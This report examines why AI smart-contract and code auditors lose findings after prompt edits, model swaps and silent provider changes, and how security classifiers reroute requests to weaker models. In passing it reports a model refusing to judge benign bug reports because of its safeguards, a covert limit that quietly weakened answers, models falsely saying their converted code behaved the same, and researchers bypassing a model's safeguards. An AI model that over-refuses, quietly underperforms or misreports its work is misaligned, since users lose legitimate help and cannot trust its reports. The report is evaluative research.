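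Unopened instructions can still affect an agent, because their names and short descriptions stay in the text the model reads. Gao and colleagues compared each agent's reasoning and actions with and without the instructions, and found a statistically significant shift in six of the seven combinations, including Opus 4.8.

In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) describe an example from office work. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to calculate an average customs-duty rate from US Treasury documents. It answered correctly without instructions but gave the same wrong answer with each of three instruction sets installed, though it opened none of them. Tank and Nama suspect that the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the sets' descriptions led it to use different figures.

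Three agents each attempted 486 office tasks, once without instructions and once with each of three sets of instructions. Across all the comparisons, the agents gained 553 tasks and lost 324 that they had previously solved. With every set of instructions, the agent lost at least two solved tasks on each of the two benchmarks. In one comparison, the agent gained 45 tasks and lost 41, so its pass rate rose by one percentage point while more than a fifth of the results changed.

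At least 32 of the 324 recorded losses are false, because the grading program couldn't evaluate certain correct spreadsheet formulas. Tank and Nama also never repeated the test without instructions, so nobody knows how many tasks the agents would have lost just by running again.

### One tool, several models

Switching the model inside an auditing tool can change far more than a few edits do. Xue and colleagues ran two tools from other developers, Pashov and Codex Security, on the 13 projects they had kept out of LucidScan's development. They left each tool at its default settings, changed only the model, and ran each combination once. The last column of the table sums the results for the individual projects.

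| Tool | Model | Average recall per project | Flaws found, out of 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pashov | Sonnet | 44.3% | 49 |
| Pashov | Terra | 42.7% | 39 |
| Pashov | Luna | 24.4% | 18 |
| Codex Security | Terra | 31.9% | 34 |
| Codex Security | Luna | 8.3% | 8 |

With Luna, Pashov found little more than a third of the flaws it found with Sonnet, and Codex Security found less than a quarter of what it found with Terra. LucidScan averaged 70.3% with Luna on the same projects, so the drop isn't simply due to Luna being too weak. Pashov and Codex Security may depend on abilities that Luna lacks, while Shuttle had revised LucidScan around Luna from the start.

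A drop this large is obvious on 13 projects with known flaws, but a small check could miss it. On three of the projects (Bankroll, Idols NFT and Uni_ai), Pashov found seven of the eight flaws with Luna and six with Sonnet, so the switch would have looked harmless in a test of those three alone.

An average can hide a loss even in a larger test. After the switch from Sonnet to Terra, Pashov's average recall fell by only 1.6 points, but it found 39 flaws instead of 49. The average gives every project the same weight, so finding one more of Bankroll's three flaws made up for most of the losses in projects with 17 or 37. These are single runs, so some of the difference is probably chance.

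Outside auditing, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effect of putting a newer model into an otherwise unchanged program that judged how relevant documents were to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored higher overall than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the judgments that the older model had got right. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, that share was 28% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so the number of new errors also depends on the prompt.

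### What a score on 120 flaws can detect

Even without cancelling gains and losses, a total on a small test is too imprecise to show the loss of one bug. If an agent finds half of 120 flaws, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The standard error is roughly how far the score would typically be from the agent's recall on a very large collection of similar flaws. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. Gao and colleagues calculated an interval of 20.8% to 36.7% for an agent that found 34 of the 120 flaws, or 28.3%. Each flaw is worth 0.8 percentage points, so losing a critical bug lowers the score by about a fifth of the standard error.

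The score in the experiment that Mansouri describes is even coarser because it is based on 61 serious flaws. Each flaw moves the score by 1.6 points, and the standard error near 50% is 6.4 points. That standard error is calculated as if the flaws were independent. Finding flaws in the same project often depends on understanding the same code, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The total becomes more precise as the list grows, but only slowly. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,500 flaws, more than twice the number of high-severity flaws that *On the Shoulders of Giants* collected from contests. On a list that long, the loss of one critical bug would lower the score by only 0.04 points.

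Comparing two versions on the same flaws removes some of the uncertainty, because a hard flaw is usually hard for both. Tank and Nama used a standard test for this, McNemar's, which ignores every item whose result stayed the same. If a change makes no real difference, each remaining item is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Suppose the auditor that went from 60 flaws to 65 gained five and lost none. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 6% of the time, so the rise would be fairly good evidence of improvement. If the auditor instead gained 20 and lost 15, chance would do so about half the time, and the same rise would be almost no evidence.

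Only 3 of Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks gained with the number lost, so it can't show whether the agent has lost the ability to solve any particular task.

### Flaw by flaw, over repeated runs

Researchers have to run both versions many times on every item to find out which losses are real. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did this for three upgrades between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions 50 times each, covering specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. They counted the newer model as reliably worse on a question if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

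Testing the three upgrades on three kinds of question gave nine comparisons. In six, the total rose, but the new model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. To check whether chance could explain this, Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between the old and new models 1,000 times and found essentially no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

Comparing a single run of each model missed more than half of the real losses. Over the nine comparisons, 202 results had become reliably worse, but the single runs showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of them. They also showed such a change in 88 other cases where the 50 runs did not confirm a loss, so about half of the warnings were unconfirmed.

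Xu and Wu chose questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the share of losses may be smaller in ordinary use. None of the questions involved auditing code, but an auditor's borderline detections can vary in the same way, as with the critical bug that LucidScan found in two of three runs.

Audit studies repeat their tests far less. Xue and colleagues ran each version of LucidScan three times in training, and Gao and colleagues ran most of their combinations only once because of the cost. Three runs per version are too few to confirm, by the usual 5% standard, that an update lost the ability to find a particular flaw. Even if the old version finds the flaw in all three runs and the new one never does, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 10% of the time.

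How many times a test should be repeated depends on how stable the findings are, and the evidence from other kinds of software is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave consistent results over three identical runs. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), three scans of one codebase found on average only 76% of the suspected bugs that ten scans reported. Known flaws were found more consistently in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Of the 158 that a model matched at least once, 134 turned up in all five runs, compared with only 14% of the reports that matched no known flaw. But the security company Snyk took its list of known flaws from its own conventional tool, which probably favours familiar patterns. Models may find subtle flaws in business logic much less consistently.

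So far, there is no dependable way to predict which items a model will start getting wrong after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals such as the model's confidence in its answer. The best signal differed between multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, and combining signals rarely helped.

A flaw-by-flaw comparison also covers only the kinds of code in the test. In an early trial, Xue and colleagues revised LucidScan on a less varied set of ten projects, and its recall there rose from 25% to 88.5%. On projects outside that set, its recall ranged from 96% for a token contract to 31% for Morpho, a lending service. They tested only the final version on the outside projects, so nobody can tell whether any earlier revision made it worse at auditing lending contracts.

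## Changes made by the model's provider

Shuttle could undo a bad edit because LucidScan's developers made the edit themselves and kept the old version. Most AI auditors also depend on a model run by a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The auditor's developer sends text to the provider and pays for the answer, but never holds a copy of the model. The provider can change how the model answers at any time, and the developer usually can't go back to the previous version to compare.

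Most of these changes leave the model's name as it was.

| What the provider changes | What happens to the name |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | A dated name, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, should keep the same weights. An undated name may move to a newer model. |
| Serving software, which runs the weights on the provider's computers | Stays the same |
| Default settings and built-in instructions of the provider's harness | Stays the same |
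| Safety filters | Stays the same |
| Routing, which picks the server or model that answers | The request keeps its name, but the response may carry another |

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, warns that the model behind an undated name can change and depends on the customer's level of access. Two audit firms could therefore request the same name and get different models. A team that downloads an open-weight model can keep both the weights and the serving software fixed, but many teams use these models through a hosted service instead. Peng and colleagues, for example, used the open-weight model GLM-5 through OpenRouter.

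Ma, Yang and Kästner argued in 2023 that developers need regression tests for rented models because providers often update them silently. Their case study was about detecting toxic comments. They also warned that ordinary software tests don't carry over well, since a model's answers vary between runs and a prompt that suits one version may not suit the next. Sheng and Lu found in August 2026 that no signal reliably predicts which correct answers an update will break, so a developer has to know when the model has changed and rerun the known cases.

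### Six changes to Claude

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when Claude got worse without a change of name. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the first, from September 2025. The second, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026.

| What went wrong | Models | Began | Ended |
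|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | Fix began 4 September |
| Answers contained stray characters or broken code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August 2025 | 4 to 12 September |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
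| Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| An instruction to write less harmed the quality of code | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

The misdirected requests in 2025 at first made up only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4's traffic. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread work between servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the routing as sticky, meaning that once a wrong server had answered a user, it tended to get that user's later requests too. An audit takes many requests, so one audit could have run mostly on the wrong servers while the next ran normally. The developer would probably have attributed the difference to chance, since audits vary between runs anyway.

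Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its score barely changes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. The Decoder reports that the symptoms differed by model and platform, and that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first requests were misrouted, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

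The three 2026 changes affected Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not the API, which programs use to call a model directly. They may therefore have affected an audit tool built on the SDK, but not one that called Opus 4.6 through the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because long pauses made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly reduced waiting. Most users kept the new default, but Anthropic reversed the change after complaints. A message in the program had explained the change, but when a tool runs Claude Code unattended, nobody is there to read it. Peng and colleagues were testing Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in late February and early March, so if they left effort at its default, their runs before and after the change used different settings. The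 effect on their scores may have been small, because more reasoning did not reliably help OpenAI's models on EVMbench.

The deleted reasoning is more worrying for audits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again at every later turn and kept only the most recent piece, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. After such a break in an audit, the agent could have lost its reasons for suspecting a function and still written a well-organized report.

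The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later asked two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

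The instruction to write less set a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks without seeing any harm. The company ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored 3% lower on one of them. A drop of that size is smaller than the standard error of a score on EVMbench's 120 flaws, so an auditor's developer who reran the whole benchmark could easily have missed it. Shorter notes could also leave out details that a later step needs to recognise a flaw, as in the vault example from LucidScan's developers.

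In both years, users noticed the decline before the company could explain it. However, complaints don't reliably show that a model has got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent Codex in October 2025, the team found several smaller issues but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Users also can only complain about failures they notice. Broken code is obvious, but when an audit report doesn't mention a flaw, users can't tell from the report whether the model missed it or the contract never had it.

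### A weaker model for security questions

The six changes were mistakes or bad trade-offs, but Anthropic also weakens some answers on purpose. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that separate AI systems, called classifiers, would check requests for dangerous uses, including cyberattacks. If a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

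Anthropic's reason is that the ability to find flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. This is a serious concern for smart contracts because an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, reproduced all 12 recent thefts in the company's own test. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and from writing working exploits. It classifies secure coding and the repair of known flaws as permitted. It considers searches for flaws that other models could also find low-risk, but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin.

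Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 removes much of the benefit an auditor would pay for in a stronger model. The switch does little harm when Opus 4.8 can also find the flaw, but a flaw that only Fable 5 could have found will probably stay in the contract, and the audit report will look complete. No published test seems to have measured how many contract flaws auditors miss because of the switch.

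The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that text the user never typed can cause a block. For example, an old audit report in a project's folder might trigger one even if the auditor's own prompt would have passed. A developer could therefore see no switches when testing a tool on a few short contracts, but many on a real project.

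Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all Fable 5 sessions. If 1% of them were security audits and every audit triggered the safeguards, audits would add only one percentage point to the average. The same help page tells people who do routine security work to expect high fallback rates.

Security workers have complained about this. The Context (2026) reports that Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo said a request to "write secure code" was enough to cause a switch, and that he guessed the filter reacts to keywords. It also cites a researcher who caused a switch by asking for a code review. SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner whose team saw far more switches than the "5% false-positive rate" it attributes to Anthropic. The 5% is a ceiling on how often the filter triggers, rightly or wrongly, so it isn't a false-positive rate. These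 are anecdotes, but Anthropic doesn't dispute the general point. It says it chose a wide margin so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner, and that it is working to narrow the margin.

The filter became stricter for a while. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US export order, which followed a report that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. An auditor who tested Fable 5 on 10 June would therefore have been using a model with a stricter filter under the same name three weeks later.

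### Does the user find out?

Anthropic's own apps show a notice when the model switches and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user turns off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic and a Fortune report on the launch describe the notice as visible, although The Context describes the switch as quiet.

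When software calls Fable 5 through the API, a blocked request does not switch automatically to another model unless the developer has asked for this. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the blocked request returns a normal, successful response, marked as a refusal and often containing no text. If an audit pipeline sends a contract in 20 parts, checks only for errors, and has three parts blocked by the filter, it receives three empty answers and may record those parts as having no flaws. A pipeline that keeps only flaws with a working demonstration can also miss a real flaw if the model refuses to write the demonstration.

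When a developer asks for automatic switching, refused requests go to a weaker model, and each response names the model that answered. For about an hour after a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model. Those responses still name the model but lack the marker for a switch, because nothing was refused. With Fable 5.1, the weaker model also can't read the reasoning that came before the switch. Anyone who receives the responses can log which model answered, but a client who receives only the finished audit report depends on the vendor to pass that information on.

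A score can reflect the work of two models if a fallback model answers requests that the first model refuses. Dedaub credited Fable 5.1 with a strong performance in its November results, but unless the testers checked which model answered, Opus 4.8 may have produced some of the answers. The test software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a fallback model only if the tester names one, and otherwise records the refusal.

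Anthropic built one safeguard that users could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the safeguard made the model give weaker help with building advanced AI systems without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, it apologised and promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests.

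The change targeted AI development, and few contract audits would have looked like that kind of work. But it shows that a provider can weaken a model for one kind of work without changing its name or apparent effort. People learned of the change only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI did something similar four months earlier, apparently without telling users at first. On 5 February 2026, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced automated monitoring of suspicious security work on GPT-5.3-Codex and warned that legitimate work might suffer. A week later, in the Hacker News forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a user posted a log in which the older GPT-5.2 had answered instead.

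One log from one user is weak evidence, but OpenAI seems to have confirmed the practice. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes a statement that OpenAI planned to add notices telling users about the rerouting, so the rerouting began before the notices did. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the notices were in place by the end of April and describes dozens of complaints about harmless work that set off the filter. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2, whatever they were about.

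For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead uses an extra check that can delay or block an answer, according to its help page. The user can retry with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the company says the check will not make Codex switch models without telling the user. If an account sends many risky-looking requests in a short time, OpenAI can apply the check to everything the account sends. Audit firms are more likely than most customers to experience this.

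On the API, OpenAI returns an error or suspends access instead of substituting another model. A customer who doesn't label requests by user can lose access for the whole organisation. These interruptions disrupt an audit, but nobody can mistake them for a clean result.

### Who gets fuller access

Both companies relax their filters for people they have vetted. OpenAI reasons that a request to find flaws in "my code" reads the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief, so it tries to establish who is asking. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Everybody gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals for work such as secure code review and sorting reports of flaws. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can test exploits in authorised settings and is meant to be more permissive but not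 much more capable.

OpenAI has since introduced access tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's help page, individual applicants may have to verify their identity and use hardware security keys. Approval covers particular people, projects and models, and Red requires a separate application. Company workspaces can use the access for approved internal work but can't extend it to customers. An audit firm could therefore use it for its own reviews, but may not be able to build it into a product for outside users. Contest entrants who prefer a pseudonym may have to identify themselves to OpenAI.

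Anthropic offers less to an ordinary auditor who wants its strongest model. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the security filter, and at launch Anthropic released it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for selected defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic said it planned a broader scheme, but on its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 it still says that it plans to consider wider access for defenders. Auditors can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, but that loosens safeguards only on the weaker Opus models.

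The filters don't stop all auditing. GPT-5.5 found about 80% of EVMbench's flaws with published instructions, so its safeguards can't have blocked much of the work on the account Gao and colleagues used. But what an auditor can find now depends partly on its access to the model, and two firms that advertise the same model may have different access.

### Evidence from contract auditors

None of these incident reports and complaints describes a smart contract auditor that stopped finding a flaw after a provider's change. The danger to contract audits is inferred from coding, general security work and tests of other tasks. The same changes probably reached some auditors, because they use the same models and harnesses. How many flaws they missed as a result, if any, is unknown. Measuring that would require repeated audits of the same code from before and during an incident, with records of the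 settings and of which model answered.

GPT-5.3-Codex's unexplained low scores in the EVMbench re-run show how hard it is to find a cause afterwards without such a record. Rerouting to GPT-5.2 probably wasn't the cause, although the tests took place within weeks of the first reports of it. Peng and colleagues used an API service, where OpenAI said it responded to suspicious requests with an error, and GPT-5.2's own scores were also unexpectedly low.

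## AI review of ordinary software compared with smart contracts

Most of the code that AI reviews is ordinary software. On the hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes a change as a "pull request", people or AI agents comment on it, and the project merges or rejects it. The reviewer therefore examines one change at a time, whereas a contract auditor has to search a whole project.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

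*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day and all of OpenAI's own. The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, a model with this access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one without it.

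OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, saw the same trade-off in agents built to find every hidden problem, which could bury the real ones under spurious reports. OpenAI wants its reviewer to comment when the expected benefit is positive:

Benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

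Suppose a comment takes half an hour to check, and a false alarm does another hour's worth of damage by wasting attention and trust. If catching the bug would save one hour later, the comment is worth making only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. If catching it would save 1,000 hours, 0.15% is enough. By this calculation, a contract auditor should report suspicions it is much less sure of, because one flaw can cost millions of dollars. A reviewer tuned for everyday code changes probably reports too little for a contract, although developers can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report more.

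### How often developers act on a comment

At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Two large independent studies have examined AI reviewers in open-source projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments, and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations.

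| Source | What counts as acting on a comment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marks the comment as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Replacement code like the reviewer's reaches the merged program | AI reviewers 16.6%, human reviewers 56.5% |

The definitions probably explain much of the spread. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, while Zhong and colleagues count only comments that contain replacement code and ignore fixes made elsewhere in the program. They still found that developers adopted a smaller share of suggestions from AI reviewers than from human reviewers. But AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group.

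An unresolved AI comment isn't necessarily a false alarm. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67 the AI was wrong, in 112 the developer had chosen the design on purpose, and in 114 the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.

None of these shares shows how many bugs the reviewers missed.

### How many known bugs the reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured recall on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had agents review that request. In its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found only later. Overall, it identified 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which is five months older.

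Opus 5 also made nearly three times as many comments as Opus 4.6. When only each model's top comment was counted, the score rose from about 36% for Opus 4.6 to 42% for Opus 5. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the extra comments were false alarms.

They also report that Opus 5 and human reviewers together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but that figure depends on how they built the test. People had caught half of the bugs, so the human score is 50% by design. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, bringing the total to 82.1%.

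*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower recall on 584 defects from another collection. The strongest agents found about a third of them, and the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The two tests used different agents and bugs, so neither score is a general recall rate for AI review.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to a contract audit. They gave agents 20 whole repositories as they were at the start of 2025, then compared the agents' reports with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents that searched a repository in a single session found fewer than 1% of the bugs. When the researchers split the code into 740 smaller jobs, the best of ten models found 20.8%.

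In the split-up test, no model had more than 8.1% of its reports match a listed bug, but a panel of AI judges considered about 85% of the reports valid, and a human check mostly supported their judgments. Most of the unmatched reports therefore described real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed. The researchers note that GPT-5.6 Sol often refused to judge reports because of its cybersecurity safeguards, even though the test covered bugs of all kinds.

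### How the settings differ

| | Smart contracts | Open-source software | A company's private software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the code | Anyone, at least as bytecode | Anyone | Mostly staff |
| Size in published tests | A few hundred to about 12,000 lines (Dedaub's audits) | 2,100 to 123,000 lines (Paina and colleagues) | Over 100,000 files on average (Yang and colleagues) |
| How a miss comes to light | Often through a theft on a public ledger | Through a bug report, perhaps years later | Through a bug report that outsiders rarely see |
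| Repair after release | Often slow or impossible | Usually possible, but users have to install it | Usually possible, and quick if the company runs the software itself |
| Reward for an attacker | Money, at once | Usually indirect | Usually indirect, such as a ransom or data to sell |

When Yang and colleagues tested four models on 800 bugs from two private repositories at a large company, performance was up to 25.5% lower than on open-source code. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% of the public ones, which explains about a fifth of the drop. The models' lack of business knowledge probably explains some of the rest. The models may also have memorised public code, which would have raised their open-source scores.

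An imperfect reviewer is much more useful when the bugs it misses can be fixed later. If an agent misses a bug in a shopping website, a tester or customer may notice it and the company can fix it that afternoon. A smart contract may be impossible to fix once it is deployed. Some ordinary software poses similar problems. Phone operating systems attract well-funded attackers, and a device that no longer receives updates is as hard to repair as a contract.

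### Misses that nobody records

A theft from a smart contract leaves a public record that researchers can replay, so they can easily tell if a reviewer wrongly called the code safe.

A missed bug in ordinary software may do nothing for years. It may produce slightly wrong figures that nobody checks, or disappear when somebody rewrites the function. A company that finds one in private code has little reason to announce it.

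Paina and colleagues estimated how slowly bugs surface by fitting curves to the dates of the fixes. They expect maintainers to fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of the bugs in their 20 repositories within ten years. Only 26% to 34% of those had surfaced in the first 18 months. A team that judged an AI reviewer by the bugs found in that time would overlook most of the missed bugs that will eventually surface.

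Records of smart contract thefts and of software bug fixes are both selective, because thieves find profitable flaws and users notice features that fail. In Paina and colleagues' data, maintainers most often fixed code that didn't handle an input it was supposed to support, while agents most often reported wrong arithmetic or comparisons.

Open-source projects keep a better record of who reviewed what than smart contract projects do. GitHub shows the AI reviewer's name next to its comments, whereas hardly anyone publishes which agent checked a contract before launch. Researchers could trace later bugs to pull requests that a named AI had reviewed without objection, but none of these studies does so. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but they give no figures.

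### When a model reviews its own code

The AI that reviews code may also have written it. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's pull request, but in 94% of them the same agent had written and reviewed the code. AI surely reviews AI-written code more often than this, because they count code that a person submits as human-written even if an AI produced it.

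The reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their misses are independent, 9% of bugs get past both, but if they always miss the same bugs, 30% still do and the second review finds nothing new. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that models from one family come close to missing the same bugs when they have no outside specification to check the code against.

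OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Pull request authors act on 46% of the reviewer's comments when Codex wrote all the code, and on 53% when a human wrote it. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective, but this comparison can't detect bugs that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing, because those bugs produce no comment. They also measured recall on known bugs, which fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when the reviewer had less time to reason. Those bugs came from the confirmed comments of an earlier AI reviewer, so the test leaves out any that both reviewers would miss.

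Other researchers have asked models directly about their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable, and identified 70 as vulnerable. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 mostly older models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. In 262 cases the new program silently behaved differently, and in 83 of these (32%) the model that wrote it answered that its behaviour had not changed. Several models never gave this wrong answer, and one always did. In one case, that model correctly explained that Python 2 and Python 3 divide whole numbers differently, but still approved the program.

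To establish a shared blind spot, researchers must also show that a different model would have done better on the same code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems, using a reviewer that could rewrite an answer but not run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
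| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 found and repaired most of its own errors. Claude repaired a few more of them, but Claude was also the better programmer. GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude on Claude's ten errors, and it broke 13 correct answers. When nobody checks a reviewer's changes to the code, a false alarm can break working code as well as waste time.

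*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

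An apparent blind spot can also be a difference in how readily models report problems. In a study by Dong (2026), *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each reviewed eight times. The OpenAI model blocked 30% of the defective programs and the Anthropic model only about 4%, but the OpenAI model also blocked 16% of the correct programs, compared with 3% for the Anthropic model. When Dong counted every problem raised, however minor, the Anthropic model flagged 59% of the defective programs and the OpenAI model 35%.

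Models from different companies still tend to find and miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared its findings with those of other models. Another model had about a 5% chance of finding a bug that Luna never found, and an 87% chance of finding one that Luna found every time. If the models' findings overlapped only by chance within each type of bug, both figures would be between 12% and 17%.

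Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes when they write code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, then ran them on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting one very bad version.

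None of the contract benchmarks gives separate results for AI-written code, so they can't show whether an auditor does worse on contracts its own model helped write.

### A hard test or an easy one?

There are good reasons to think that smart contracts make AI review look worse than it is. The flaws found in audit contests or exploited in thefts are often those left after tools and people have removed the easy bugs, and a thief can need only one that a reviewer missed. A reviewer of everyday software changes also sees many simpler mistakes, and Opus 5 caught four fifths of the ones that human reviewers had caught.

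But smart contracts are also short, often well documented and easy to run on a copy of the blockchain. Bugs in ordinary software may depend on a particular computer or show up only when a person looks at the screen. In Paina and colleagues' test, maintainers fixed both kinds of bug more often than agents reported them.

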